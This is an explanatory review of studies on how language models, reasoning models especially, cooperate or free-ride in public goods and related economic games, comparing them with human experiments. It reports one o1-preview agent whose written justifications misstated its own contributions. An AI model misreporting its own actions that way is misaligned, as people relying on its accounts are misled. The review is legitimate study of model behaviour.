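# "Corrupted by Reasoning": do reasoning language models free-ride in public goods games?

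## How does the game work, and which models played it?

In *Corrupted by reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a language model play a repeated public goods game, an experiment economists use to study cooperation. The non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o, mostly kept contributing to the common pool. The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to work through a long chain of thought before answering, contributed less, and groups of o1-mini increasingly free-rode.

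In a public goods game, each player gets some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all the players, including those who contributed nothing. Henrich (2006), an anthropologist commenting in *Science*, gives recycling, voting and donating blood as everyday examples in which one person gives something up and the whole group benefits. A free-rider benefits without contributing. When a group plays the game repeatedly with no way to penalise free-riders, contributions usually drop to near zero, because willing contributors hate being exploited and cut back.

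Letting players fine one another can stop contributions from falling. But a fine costs the player who imposes it, while everyone gains if the free-rider starts contributing, so enforcement is itself a public good. A player who contributes but never punishes does better than one who does both. Economists call this second-order free-riding, and it gave them a reason to doubt that a group with punishment could last if its members could leave for a group without it.

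### The experiment with students

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested that doubt in an experiment published in *Science* in 2006. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues copied its design. Gürerk's 2007 doctoral thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*, has the fullest account of the original experiment. Eighty-four students at the University of Erfurt played in seven groups of twelve for 30 rounds. At the start of every round, each student chose between a sanctioning institution (SI), whose members could pay to reward or punish one another after contributing, and a sanction-free institution (SFI), which had the same kind of common pool but no sanctions.

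Only 36.9% of the students chose the SI in the first round. SI members earned 38.1 tokens on average in that round, compared with 44.4 in the SFI, because some of them spent heavily on punishing low contributors. A free-rider (someone who contributed 5 or fewer of 20 tokens) earned 30.2 in the SI and 49.7 in the SFI.

Contributions in the SFI then decayed in the usual way, and the order of earnings reversed. From the fifth round on, a high contributor in the SI (15 tokens or more) earned more than a free-rider in the SFI. Students moved to the SI, and by the last round 92.9% of them were there, contributing 19.4 tokens on average. In about 80% of the moves from the SFI to the SI, the student contributed more after moving. On arrival, 62.9% of students began punishing immediately, although a player interested only in tokens would have left that to others. Punishing cost less as low contributions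 became rare, and towards the end it cost a high contributor less than 2% of their payoff.

Punishment seems to have raised contributions more than rewards did. In Gürerk's regression, each punishment token was associated with a rise of about 0.44 tokens in the next contribution, while rewards had no significant effect. In a follow-up experiment with a rewards-only institution, contributions started fairly high and then fell.

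The direction of this human pattern holds up well, though its size varies between populations. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, reran the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. Five of the seven met every criterion the team had set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9% of players were in the sanctioning institution (SI) in the final round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, SI members did not earn significantly more than those outside it.

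### One round, step by step

The language models played by nearly the same rules, in groups of seven instead of twelve.

1. Each agent chooses the SI or the SFI. For that round it plays only with the agents that made the same choice.
2. Each agent gets 20 tokens and pays any number of them into its institution's pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among that institution's members.
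3. Each agent gets another 20 tokens. SFI members simply keep them. SI members see what the others in the SI paid in and can spend tokens on them: a reward costs the giver 1 token and adds 1 to the receiver's payoff, and a punishment costs the giver 1 and removes 3.

An agent's payoff for the round is the sum of two parts:

- Contribution stage: 20 − c + (1.6 / m) × C
- Sanctioning stage: 20 − s + r − 3p in the SI, and 20 in the SFI

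Here c is the agent's own contribution, C is the total that all members of its institution contributed, and m is the number of members. The agent spends s tokens on sanctions and receives r reward tokens and p punishment tokens.

Suppose all seven agents are in the SI.

| What happens | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|
| All seven pay in 20 | 52 | – |
| Nobody pays in anything | – | 40 |
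| Six pay in 20, one pays in nothing | 47.4 | 67.4 |
| The same, and each contributor spends 1 token on punishing the free-rider | 46.4 | 49.4 |

A lone free-rider that keeps its 20 tokens earns 15.4 more than the 52 it would have had by contributing, and each of the other six agents loses 4.6. Six punishment tokens take away 18, which is more than the free-rider gained, while five take away 15 and leave it slightly ahead. Even after six, the free-rider finishes the round with more than the agents that punished it, and any one of them would have kept one more token by leaving the punishment to the others. A reward only moves a token from giver to receiver, so a group in which everyone rewards everyone else still averages at most 52.

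For each token it contributes, an agent gets back 1.6/m tokens, where m is the number of agents in its institution. That return is 0.8 tokens in an institution of two and 0.23 in an institution of seven, so an agent that shares its institution loses on every token it contributes and has an incentive to free-ride. An agent alone in its institution gets back 1.6 tokens. Gürerk's rules removed this gain by giving a student who was alone a flat 40 tokens, but the printed instructions for the models contain no such rule. In round 14, one o1-preview agent worked out that, alone in the SI, it could turn 20 tokens into 32 and finish the round with 52.

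### When is free-riding the rational choice?

In a single round without punishment, an agent that cares only about its own tokens does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, as long as it shares its institution with at least one other agent. Once the agents have chosen their institution, universal free-riding is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Each agent then earns 40 tokens, although they could all have earned 52.

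Repeating the game does not give selfish players a reason to contribute if everybody knows which round is the last and expects everybody else to be equally selfish. In the last round there is no later behaviour to influence, so nobody pays to punish and nobody has a reason to contribute. Nothing that happens in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so the same argument applies to that round and to each one before it. People do not play like this. The Erfurt students knew there would be 30 rounds, and nearly all of them were still contributing in the thirtieth.

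A purely selfish agent can have good reason to cooperate if it doesn't know when the game will end. Suppose seven agents each contribute 20 tokens per round, and all will stop for good as soon as anyone free-rides. An agent that free-rides gains 15.4 tokens in that round but loses 12 in every later round, because it earns 40 instead of 52. If q is the probability that another round follows the current one, the expected number of further rounds is q/(1 − q). Free-riding therefore loses tokens on average when 12 × q/(1 − q) is greater than 15.4, or when q is above about 56%. An agent that expects even two more rounds should keep contributing. This holds even if agents have no punishment tokens and can't tell who free-rode.

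Universal free-riding is also an equilibrium, however long the game lasts. If the other agents contribute nothing, an agent only loses by contributing, unless its example changes what they do. The rational choice therefore depends a good deal on what the agent expects from the others. Guala (2010) argues that the institutions people develop outside the laboratory typically work by turning finite games into indefinitely repeated ones, without costly punishment.

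In a full SI of seven, an agent does better to contribute if it expects to receive six or more punishment tokens for free-riding. Punishing can also benefit the punisher. If a free-rider responds by contributing 20 tokens in the next round, every other member gains 4.6, so a single token that prompts this change could return more than four times its cost. But members that spent nothing on punishment gain the same 4.6, so the second-order problem remains.

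The language models' printed prompts give the number of the current round but never the total, so the agents were closer to the uncertain ending than to the known one, unless a model guessed a total such as 10 or 15. This affects how to interpret the free-riding. In their online summary, also titled *Corrupted by reasoning*, the researchers write that it "isn't faulty reasoning" but individual optimisation within the rules of the game. That is right for an agent in an SFI where everyone else has stopped contributing, but less obviously right for a whole group that settles at 40 tokens a round when the same agents could have earned 52 in the other institution.

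### The models and their instructions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the games between January 1 and March 10, 2025. Each run lasted 15 rounds, half as many as the students played, and all seven agents in a run were copies of one model.

| Model | Developer | Type | Runs | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Non-reasoning | 5 | $1.04 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Non-reasoning | 5 | $7.16 |
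| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | Non-reasoning | 5 | $0.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | Non-reasoning | 5 | $0.28 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | Reasoning | 5 | $6.81 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Reasoning | 1 | $55.49 |
| o3-mini, low effort | OpenAI | Reasoning | 5 | $1.99 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | OpenAI | Reasoning | 5 | $2.41 |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | Reasoning | 1 | $8.39 |

The three o3-mini rows are one model at three settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. Because of cost, o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini each played only one game, so any result the paper reports for either rests on that game. The nine entries played 37 games in total. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI. All nine entries are now old, and the newest, o3-mini, dates from January 2025.

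The agents could not communicate with one another. Before each decision, an agent saw its own record, including its earlier justifications, and anonymous data on the other agents from a limited number of recent rounds: each agent's choice of institution, contribution, sanctions and payoff. The program reshuffled the agents' numbers every round, so an agent could see that another had free-ridden but could not identify it in the next round, or retaliate against an agent that had punished it. The students had played under the same anonymity, but they learned how many people were in each institution before deciding what to contribute. The contribution prompt, as printed, has no place for that number. The prompts also omit the fact that the other players are copies of the same model.

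In each round, an agent received up to three prompts, one to choose an institution, one to choose a contribution and, in the SI, one to assign rewards and punishments. All three first state that the agent is "participating in a public goods game", then explain the rules and the payoff formula. A model whose training data included the game could therefore recognise it at once.

The standard prompts do not give the agent a goal, such as earning as much as it can or looking after the group. The students had a reason to care about tokens, since 100 were worth one euro and the average student went home with 24 euros. A language model's only hints about what counts as doing well are the running total of its payoff and its rank, which ends each round's entry in the printed sample of the history it sees. The overview that Gürerk describes for the students listed contributions, sanctions and payoffs,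 but no ranking.

The prompt for choosing an institution also tells every model, reasoning or not, to "reason deeply about the best strategy". The reply must follow a fixed format, with a field for the agent's reasoning before the field for its decision, so GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B also wrote out a justification before each move. Unlike them, o1 and o3-mini worked through a long chain of thought before they began writing their justifications.

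## What did the models do, and how did they justify it?

Llama-3.3-70B was the most cooperative model. Its agents contributed 18.71 of their 20 tokens on average, joined the sanctioning institution (SI) almost every time and never free-rode. The least cooperative model was o1-mini, whose agents contributed 5.39 tokens and free-rode in 69% of their decisions. The table compares Llama with the reasoning models and with the Erfurt students.

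| | Mean contribution (of 20) | Chose the SI | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 99.6% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28.0% | 69.3% |
| Students | 18.3 (SI members only) | 92.9% (last round) | near 0% (last rounds) |

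The other three non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, contributed about 14 tokens on average and also hardly ever free-rode. By a simple average, the four non-reasoning models contributed 77% of their tokens and the five reasoning configurations 48%. The reasoning average drops to 44% if every run counts equally, because o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini played only one run each. In their online summary, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give looser figures of over 90% for "traditional" models and about 40% for reasoning models, although Llama was the only model that contributed more than 90%.

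Low-effort o3-mini and o1-preview both contributed a little over 9 tokens on average, but their behaviour was very different. o1-preview's agents nearly always went to one extreme, contributing 15 tokens or more in 44% of their decisions and 5 or fewer in 51%. The low-effort o3-mini agents never contributed 15 or more and seldom contributed 5 or fewer.

The students' average of 18.3 tokens isn't directly comparable with Llama's 18.71, because it leaves out students in the sanction-free institution (SFI), where most of them started. Those students contributed only 2.9 tokens, according to Gürerk. Including them, students contributed about 9 tokens in the first round. Llama's average covers all its agents in all rounds, so Llama groups reached high cooperation faster than the students did.

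Students in Valencia cooperated less than those in Erfurt. When Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment there, 91.7% of participants were in the SI in the last round, but they contributed only 10.67 tokens on average. This average is closer to medium-effort o3-mini's than to Llama's.

### Four patterns over time

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the models into four patterns according to how their contributions changed over the 15 rounds:

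- **Increasingly cooperative:** In groups of all four non-reasoning models, contributions rose and stayed high. Nearly all the agents soon joined the SI, except in the GPT-4o-mini groups.
- **Increasingly defecting:** The o1-mini agents left the SI, and their contributions fell towards zero.
- **No change:** Low-effort and medium-effort o3-mini agents mostly kept contributing about 10 tokens.
- **Unstable:** Agents running o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperating and free-riding.

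The paper follows one o1-mini agent through its decisions. In round 1 the agent joined the SI, reasoning that sanctions would let it encourage higher contributions, and contributed 10 tokens. It finished the round with about −11 tokens, which it attributed to punishment by the other agents. In round 2 it moved to the SFI and contributed nothing. It argued that the others had been contributing about 10 tokens and that nobody in the SFI could make it do the same. In round 6 it still cited round 1, its only round in the SI, as its reason to stay away. By round 10 the agent was still free-riding, and the others in the SFI were also contributing little or nothing.

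This agent had not been free-riding when the others punished it. Its contribution seems to have been typical for its group. If all seven agents had contributed 10 tokens, each would have earned 46 without sanctions, so sanctions probably reduced this agent's payoff by more than 50. In this case, misdirected punishment drove a moderate contributor out of the SI, and it then began to free-ride.

A Llama agent instead raised its contribution from 10 tokens in round 1 to 18 in round 3 and 20 in round 6. It justified the full 20 by arguing that this would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This is wrong within a single round, because the agent gets back less than it contributes. The argument holds only if a high contribution leads others to contribute more or to send rewards, which the agent also hoped for. The o1-mini agent described the incentives of a single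 round more accurately, but o1-mini groups earned less.

One medium-effort o3-mini agent joined the sanctioning institution (SI) and contributed exactly 10 tokens in every round, as did the other six agents in its group. It first chose 10 as a compromise between its own interest and the group's, and later justified it mainly by saying that everyone else was contributing 10. Each agent earned 46 tokens a round, halfway between the 40 they would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and the 52 if everyone had contributed everything. None of them tried contributing more to see whether the others would follow.

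Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that this agent didn't consider "end-game effects" in round 15. But the prompts never gave the number of rounds, so the agent could not have known that the game was about to end. The five runs at medium effort were also not all this uniform. Agents contributed 15 tokens or more in 11% of their decisions, and their average payoff was well below 46, so some must have punished one another.

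An o1-preview agent cooperated in the SI at first, then switched to the SFI in round 4 for what it called a guaranteed 40 tokens. It later returned to the SI and earned 66 tokens in round 9, helped by 19 reward tokens that other agents paid for. Cooperation in the SI then declined again.

### Who punished, and what did it cost?

Three of the five reasoning configurations (o1-mini, o1-preview and low-effort o3-mini) avoided the institution with sanctions (SI) more than half the time. High-effort o3-mini chose it in 70% of decisions and medium-effort o3-mini in all of them.

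Inside the SI, all the models gave more rewards than punishments. The students gave 1.66 punishment tokens for each reward token, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 to 0.88. None of the non-reasoning models went above 0.50. o3-mini had the two highest ratios, 0.71 at medium effort and 0.88 at high effort. Gürerk reports a standard error of 0.60 for the students' ratio, so the gap between the students and high-effort o3-mini could be due to chance.

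A ratio doesn't show how much punishment there was, and the paper doesn't report the amount separately. The rules make it possible to calculate it from the payoffs. For the group as a whole, each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens, each reward token adds nothing and each punishment token takes away 4. Across all the agents in a run:

Average payoff = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per agent

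The last column below comes from this calculation, not from the paper. The student rows cover only SI members. Their first-round figures come from Gürerk, and their last-round figures come from a reanalysis of the original data by Lo Iacono and colleagues.

| | Payoff with no punishment | Actual payoff | Punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 45.5 | 43.5 | 0.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 45.6 | 43.7 | 0.5 |
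| o3-mini, medium effort | 46.6 | 41.5 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 47.5 | 37.0 | 2.6 |
| Students, first round | 47.6 | 38.1 | 2.4 |
| Students, last round | 51.6 | 51.4 | less than 0.1 |

The estimate for medium effort is rough. The paper's total payoff for the game implies 42.9 tokens a round instead of 41.5, which would mean 0.9 punishment tokens.

GPT-4o's payoff was almost exactly what its contributions alone would produce, which means its agents hardly ever punished. High-effort o3-mini had the highest average contribution of the reasoning configurations, but its agents lost more than 10 tokens a round to punishment. They earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

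The students punished heavily in the first round but had almost stopped by the last. The high-effort o3-mini agents punished about as much on average over all 15 rounds as the students did in their first, and they still free-rode in 30% of their decisions. There was only one run, so it's hard to know whether this would happen again, but it would be wrong to say that reasoning models in general punish less.

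It is also unclear what the low punishment in the non-reasoning groups means. Nobody was free-riding in the Llama groups, so there was little to deter. One Llama agent proposed rewarding everyone who had contributed fully and potentially punishing those who had not, "if there were any". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take the models' preference for rewards as a reason to doubt whether they understand deterrence, but putting a persistent free-rider into a Llama group would test this better.

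### The written justifications

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave GPT-4o short definitions of 15 types of justification and had it label the agents' written justifications, assigning more than one type where needed. The types include cooperative arguments, free-riding, concern for reputation, risk aversion and moral considerations. The researchers checked the labelling by hand, and they cite earlier work in which similar labels agreed well with human ones. GPT-4o was also one of the players, so it labelled its own justifications as well as those of the other models.

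The table gives the share of justifications for contribution decisions that contained each type of argument.

| Argument | Increasingly cooperative | Increasingly defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with the other agents | 91.5% | 28.1% |
| Nash equilibrium or similar self-interested strategy | 3.6% | 35.9% |
| Free-riding on others' contributions | 0.1% | 28.3% |
| Any economic argument, including the two above | 86.4% | 92.0% |

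The "increasingly defecting" column contains only o1-mini, so it shows how one reasoning model differed from four non-reasoning ones, and o3-mini looked different from all of them. In the "no change" groups, 72.1% of the justifications for contributions included a cooperative argument.

Both columns contain many economic arguments. The cooperative models wrote about payoffs nearly as often as o1-mini did, but they usually connected higher payoffs with cooperation.

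o1-mini's agents also stood out for their caution when choosing an institution. Risk aversion appeared in 36.7% of their justifications, compared with 5.8% for the cooperative models, and a wish to avoid complexity in 27.3%, compared with 0.4%. Free-riding appeared in only 20.4%. Many apparently left the SI at least partly because they considered it risky or complicated, like the agent that lost so much in round 1.

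Some of the paper's other percentages are unreliable. Many are starred, meaning no confidence interval is available, and the starred values often repeat exactly across groups. For contribution decisions, "social norms and conformity" is 25.9% for all three of the less cooperative patterns. The paper also lists o1-mini's risk aversion at 20.8% for these decisions, although the wider category that includes it is only 6.3%. The starred numbers are therefore probably not separate measurements for each group. None of the figures in the table above is starred.

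A bigger problem is that the justifications may not explain why the agents acted as they did. The analysis doesn't include the chain of thought that o1 and o3-mini produced before writing them. An agent's actions can also contradict what it writes. In round 15, the o1-preview agent described above wrote that it was contributing 20 tokens, then contributed 10. It also gave conflicting accounts of round 8, writing once that it was in the SFI and contributed nothing, and another time that it was in the SI and contributed 20.

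How the games went could also partly explain the differences between groups. Once everyone in the SFI has stopped contributing, an agent has few cooperative reasons left to give, whatever started the decline. Seeing their own earlier justifications may have encouraged agents to repeat themselves. First-round justifications would be better evidence of each model's initial disposition, because agents gave them before seeing what the others would do. In the printed examples, the Llama, o1-mini and medium-effort o3-mini agents all began by joining the SI and contributing 10 tokens.

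### Do the results hold when the game changes?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also changed the rules and prompts for two models, Llama and o1-mini. They tested each change in one run per model, compared with five for the original game.

| Version of the game | Llama: share of tokens contributed | o1-mini: share of tokens contributed | o1-mini: chose the SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
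| Pool multiplied by 1.2 | 93.7% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| Pool multiplied by 2.5 | 94.0% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Punishment removes 1 token instead of 3 | 94.0% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| Punishment costs the giver 3 tokens instead of 1 | 92.3% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| 10 tokens to contribute from | 94.7% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| 40 tokens to contribute from | 85.8% | 15.1% | 19.0% |

Llama contributed far more than o1-mini in every version, so the gap between them doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the original rules. But o1-mini's contributions ranged from 7% to 50% of its tokens across versions.

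o1-mini's fall to 7% is odd, because multiplying the pool by 2.5 makes cooperation more attractive. An agent gets back 0.36 of each token it contributes instead of 0.23, and if all seven agents contribute everything, each earns 70 tokens instead of 52. But o1-mini also contributed less than in the original game when the multiplier was lowered to 1.2. Each version was run only once, so these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

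The free-riding rates in the 10- and 40-token versions are hard to compare with the others because the researchers kept the cut-off at 5 tokens. An agent with 10 tokens counts as a free-rider even if it contributes half of them. This is probably why Llama, which never free-rode in the original game, has a rate of 6.7% in the 10-token version. That is 7 decisions out of 105, which would result if all seven agents had contributed 5 tokens in the first round.

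The last test kept the original rules but presented the game as a story about a community project. Agents became community members, the SI became the "Accountable Group", and the SFI became the "Independent Group". Llama again contributed 94% of its tokens. The o1-mini agents free-rode in 45.7% of their decisions, down from 69.3%, even though they chose the SI about as often as before.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the models' strategic calculations matter more than the wording. A drop of 24 percentage points, if more runs confirm it, would suggest that the wording affects o1-mini's behavior a good deal. But the story version changed more than the names of things. Agents were told that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and were asked to consider what was best for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". They also had to give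 their choice of institution and their contribution before the justification, reversing the original order. Any of these changes could have reduced the free-riding.

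## Is reasoning what lowers cooperation?

Reasoning is partly what lowers cooperation. Making a model reason step by step can sharply reduce cooperation in a game it plays only once. In repeated games, the effect varies widely between models. Some cooperate much less when they reason, others cooperate about as much, and a few cooperate more.

*Corrupted by reasoning* could not isolate the effect of reasoning. It did not compare any reasoning model with a version of itself without reasoning, and even the "non-reasoning" agents wrote out their reasons before deciding. All the reasoning models also came from OpenAI, so their low contributions might reflect how OpenAI trained them. The company alone can't be the explanation, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini contributed 13.71 and 14.88 tokens on average.

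The paper's closest approach to a controlled comparison is its test of o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's average contribution rose from 9.28 tokens at low effort to 11.07 at medium and 12.57 at high, the opposite of what the paper's title would suggest. The low and medium averages each come from five runs, and the occasional free-riding at low effort disappeared at medium. The high-effort average comes from one unstable run, so it adds little evidence. Even at high effort, o3-mini contributed less than any of the non-reasoning models.

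### Asking GPT-4o to reason

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested the effect of reasoning more directly by varying how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o played a one-shot, four-player public goods game in which it could contribute all of its tokens or keep them all. Each token contributed returned half a token to every player.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then had it divide the decision into steps and work through them. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps, and to 33% with 15 steps. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

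The model stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the added reasoning caused the drop. It is less clear which aspect of the reasoning mattered. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the fifth step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". That step gives the model a selfish goal as well as a way to analyse the game, and with that goal, keeping the money is the correct choice in a one-shot game.

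GPT-4o also wrote out its reasons in *Corrupted by reasoning*, where it never free-rode. Its justifications were brief, and because the game was repeated, a high contribution could influence what the other players did next.

### Reasoning models and their closest relatives

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of the public goods game and of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

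| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 96 / 20 | 95 / 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 100 / 2 | 96 / 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 23 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 99 / 93 | 100 / 96 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, including those from Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, so the pattern isn't peculiar to OpenAI. But only the Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair compares the same model with reasoning on and off, and its cooperation hardly fell. The other pairs compare separately trained models, so their much larger gaps could come from differences in training. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated little in this comparison, although it had contributed about 14 of 20 tokens in the repeated game.

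The results on punishment are mixed. Li and Shirado measured it in three games: refusing a low offer, punishing someone who had treated the player badly, and punishing someone who had treated a third person badly. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less in all three, although o1's difference from GPT-4o in refusing offers could be due to chance. When a third person was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished less in the second game, but more in the other two. Reasoning can therefore reduce a model's own cooperation without making it less willing to pay to punish others.

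### Groups that mix GPT-4o and o1

In a repeated version of the game, Li and Shirado formed groups of four with every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1. The groups played ten rounds, but the agents were told only that "future interactions are uncertain".

Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept cooperating at close to the maximum, while groups of four o1 agents cooperated about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, and the o1 groups averaged 740.

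In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less while sharing in what GPT-4o contributed. But groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. The two models became more alike as they played, with GPT-4o contributing less often and o1 more often. So o1 was responding to the other agents and not simply free-riding regardless of what they did, but it lowered GPT-4o's cooperation more than GPT-4o raised o1's.

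### Is this how people behave?

Li and Shirado took their title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, which found that people who decided quickly in public goods games contributed more than those who took longer. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is often to cooperate, and that with time to reflect they can override it out of self-interest. They supported this with experiments that made some participants decide within ten seconds and others wait.

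The effect of time pressure did not replicate well. In 2017, a group of 21 laboratories published a joint replication of one of these experiments. When they compared everyone assigned to each condition, contributions differed by less than half a percentage point, compared with 8.6 points in the original data. About two-thirds of the participants under time pressure had missed the deadline. Excluding them made time pressure appear to raise contributions by about 10 points, but that comparison is unreliable because people who answer in time may differ from those who don't.

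The evidence that deliberation reduces cooperation is therefore stronger for GPT-4o than for people. "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed" is a doubtful description of human behaviour, and the human research gives little support to the idea that language models inherited the pattern from people.

### Longer games with reasoning on and off

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with and without written reasoning in much longer games. Two or three copies of a model played for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told them to maximise their total payoff in the long run and stated that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The copies either wrote up to 500 words of reasoning before choosing or gave only their choice. The researchers also varied how many past rounds the copies could see, from none to 80.

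Across all seven models and four games, the published cooperation rates average 60% without reasoning and 50% with it. Cooperation was lower with reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, higher in four and the same in seven. Some drops were much larger than the average. With 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in a trust game 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. That figure comes from a table that lists, for each model, only the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most.

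The public goods game alone gives a less uniform picture. These are the cooperation rates with 80 rounds of history:

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 97.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 50.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 69.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0% | 53.0% |

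Gemma never contributed when it answered without reasoning, but contributed more than half the time when it reasoned first. The comparison is least informative for the two GPT-OSS models. OpenAI trained them to reason before answering, so they may have done so even when told to output only a choice.

The effect of reasoning also depends on whether the agent can see past rounds. When Llama-3.3-70B could see none, it contributed 100% of the time without reasoning and 2.9% of the time with it. With even one round of history, it contributed almost every time in both conditions. Its behavior with reasoning is close to that of a rational, selfish agent, because contributing can benefit such an agent only if the others can see it and respond.

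For several other models, though, reasoning over a long history lowered cooperation. Liu and colleagues found that as the visible history grew, the agents wrote less about future cooperation. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about the long-run benefits of cooperating. Its cooperation in the public goods game with 80 rounds of history rose from 50.3% to 99.9%, and it also rose in three games that were not in the training examples. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, not for the final decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. Either way, a model can reason at length and still cooperate almost every time.

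### A wider comparison

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest evidence against a general effect of reasoning. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the players were told this at the start.

Three pairs allow a comparison with and without reasoning:

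- **DeepSeek:** R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time and V3 31.0%.
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash:** 26.5% with thinking and 28.5% without.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5:** 39.3% with thinking and 39.8% without.

R1 cooperated only slightly more than V3, but this reverses the order that Li and Shirado found in one-shot games. The difference seems to come from forgiveness, which is impossible in a game with only one round. After an opponent defected, R1 cooperated in the next round 22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3. After an opponent cooperated, R1 was slightly less cooperative than V3.

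Llama-3.3-70B, the best cooperator in *Corrupted by reasoning*, cooperated only 19.9% of the time in Affonso's games. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time there, though it had contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods games. Affonso's rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because his prompts gave the options neutral labels such as J and F and the rates combine several kinds of game and opponent. But defecting opponents can't explain Llama's low rate, because it cooperated more often after an opponent defected than after one cooperated. A model's cooperation in one experiment evidently predicts its cooperation in another poorly, whether or not it reasons.

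Across the 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus was one of nine models that played only against fixed strategies, once per game and strategy, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Their opponents' behaviour can't explain the gap, because in the first round Opus already cooperated 100% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.4%.

Affonso concludes that a model's provider explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The supporting table gives each provider's average but doesn't show how much of the variation each factor explains. Based on a calculation from the 25 published rates, the provider accounts for about 40% of the variance, but randomly sorting the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25%. Whether Affonso classed a model as "thinking" accounts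 for about 1%.

That 1% is hard to interpret, because only three models had the label. Affonso listed GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Pro as non-thinking, although their developers built them to reason before answering. Relabelling them would not produce a simple pattern, because the two GPT-5 models were the least cooperative, at 1.5% and 6.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% of the time.

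Cooperation also changed in opposite directions in OpenAI's and Google's models. Among OpenAI's Mini models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Both trends had exceptions, since GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies added more reasoning to their models over this period, so reasoning alone can't explain the opposite trends.

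### Which explanation fits best?

No single explanation covers all these results, but most of them make sense if reasoning helps a model pursue a goal, while its training and the prompt influence what that goal is and what the model expects from the other players.

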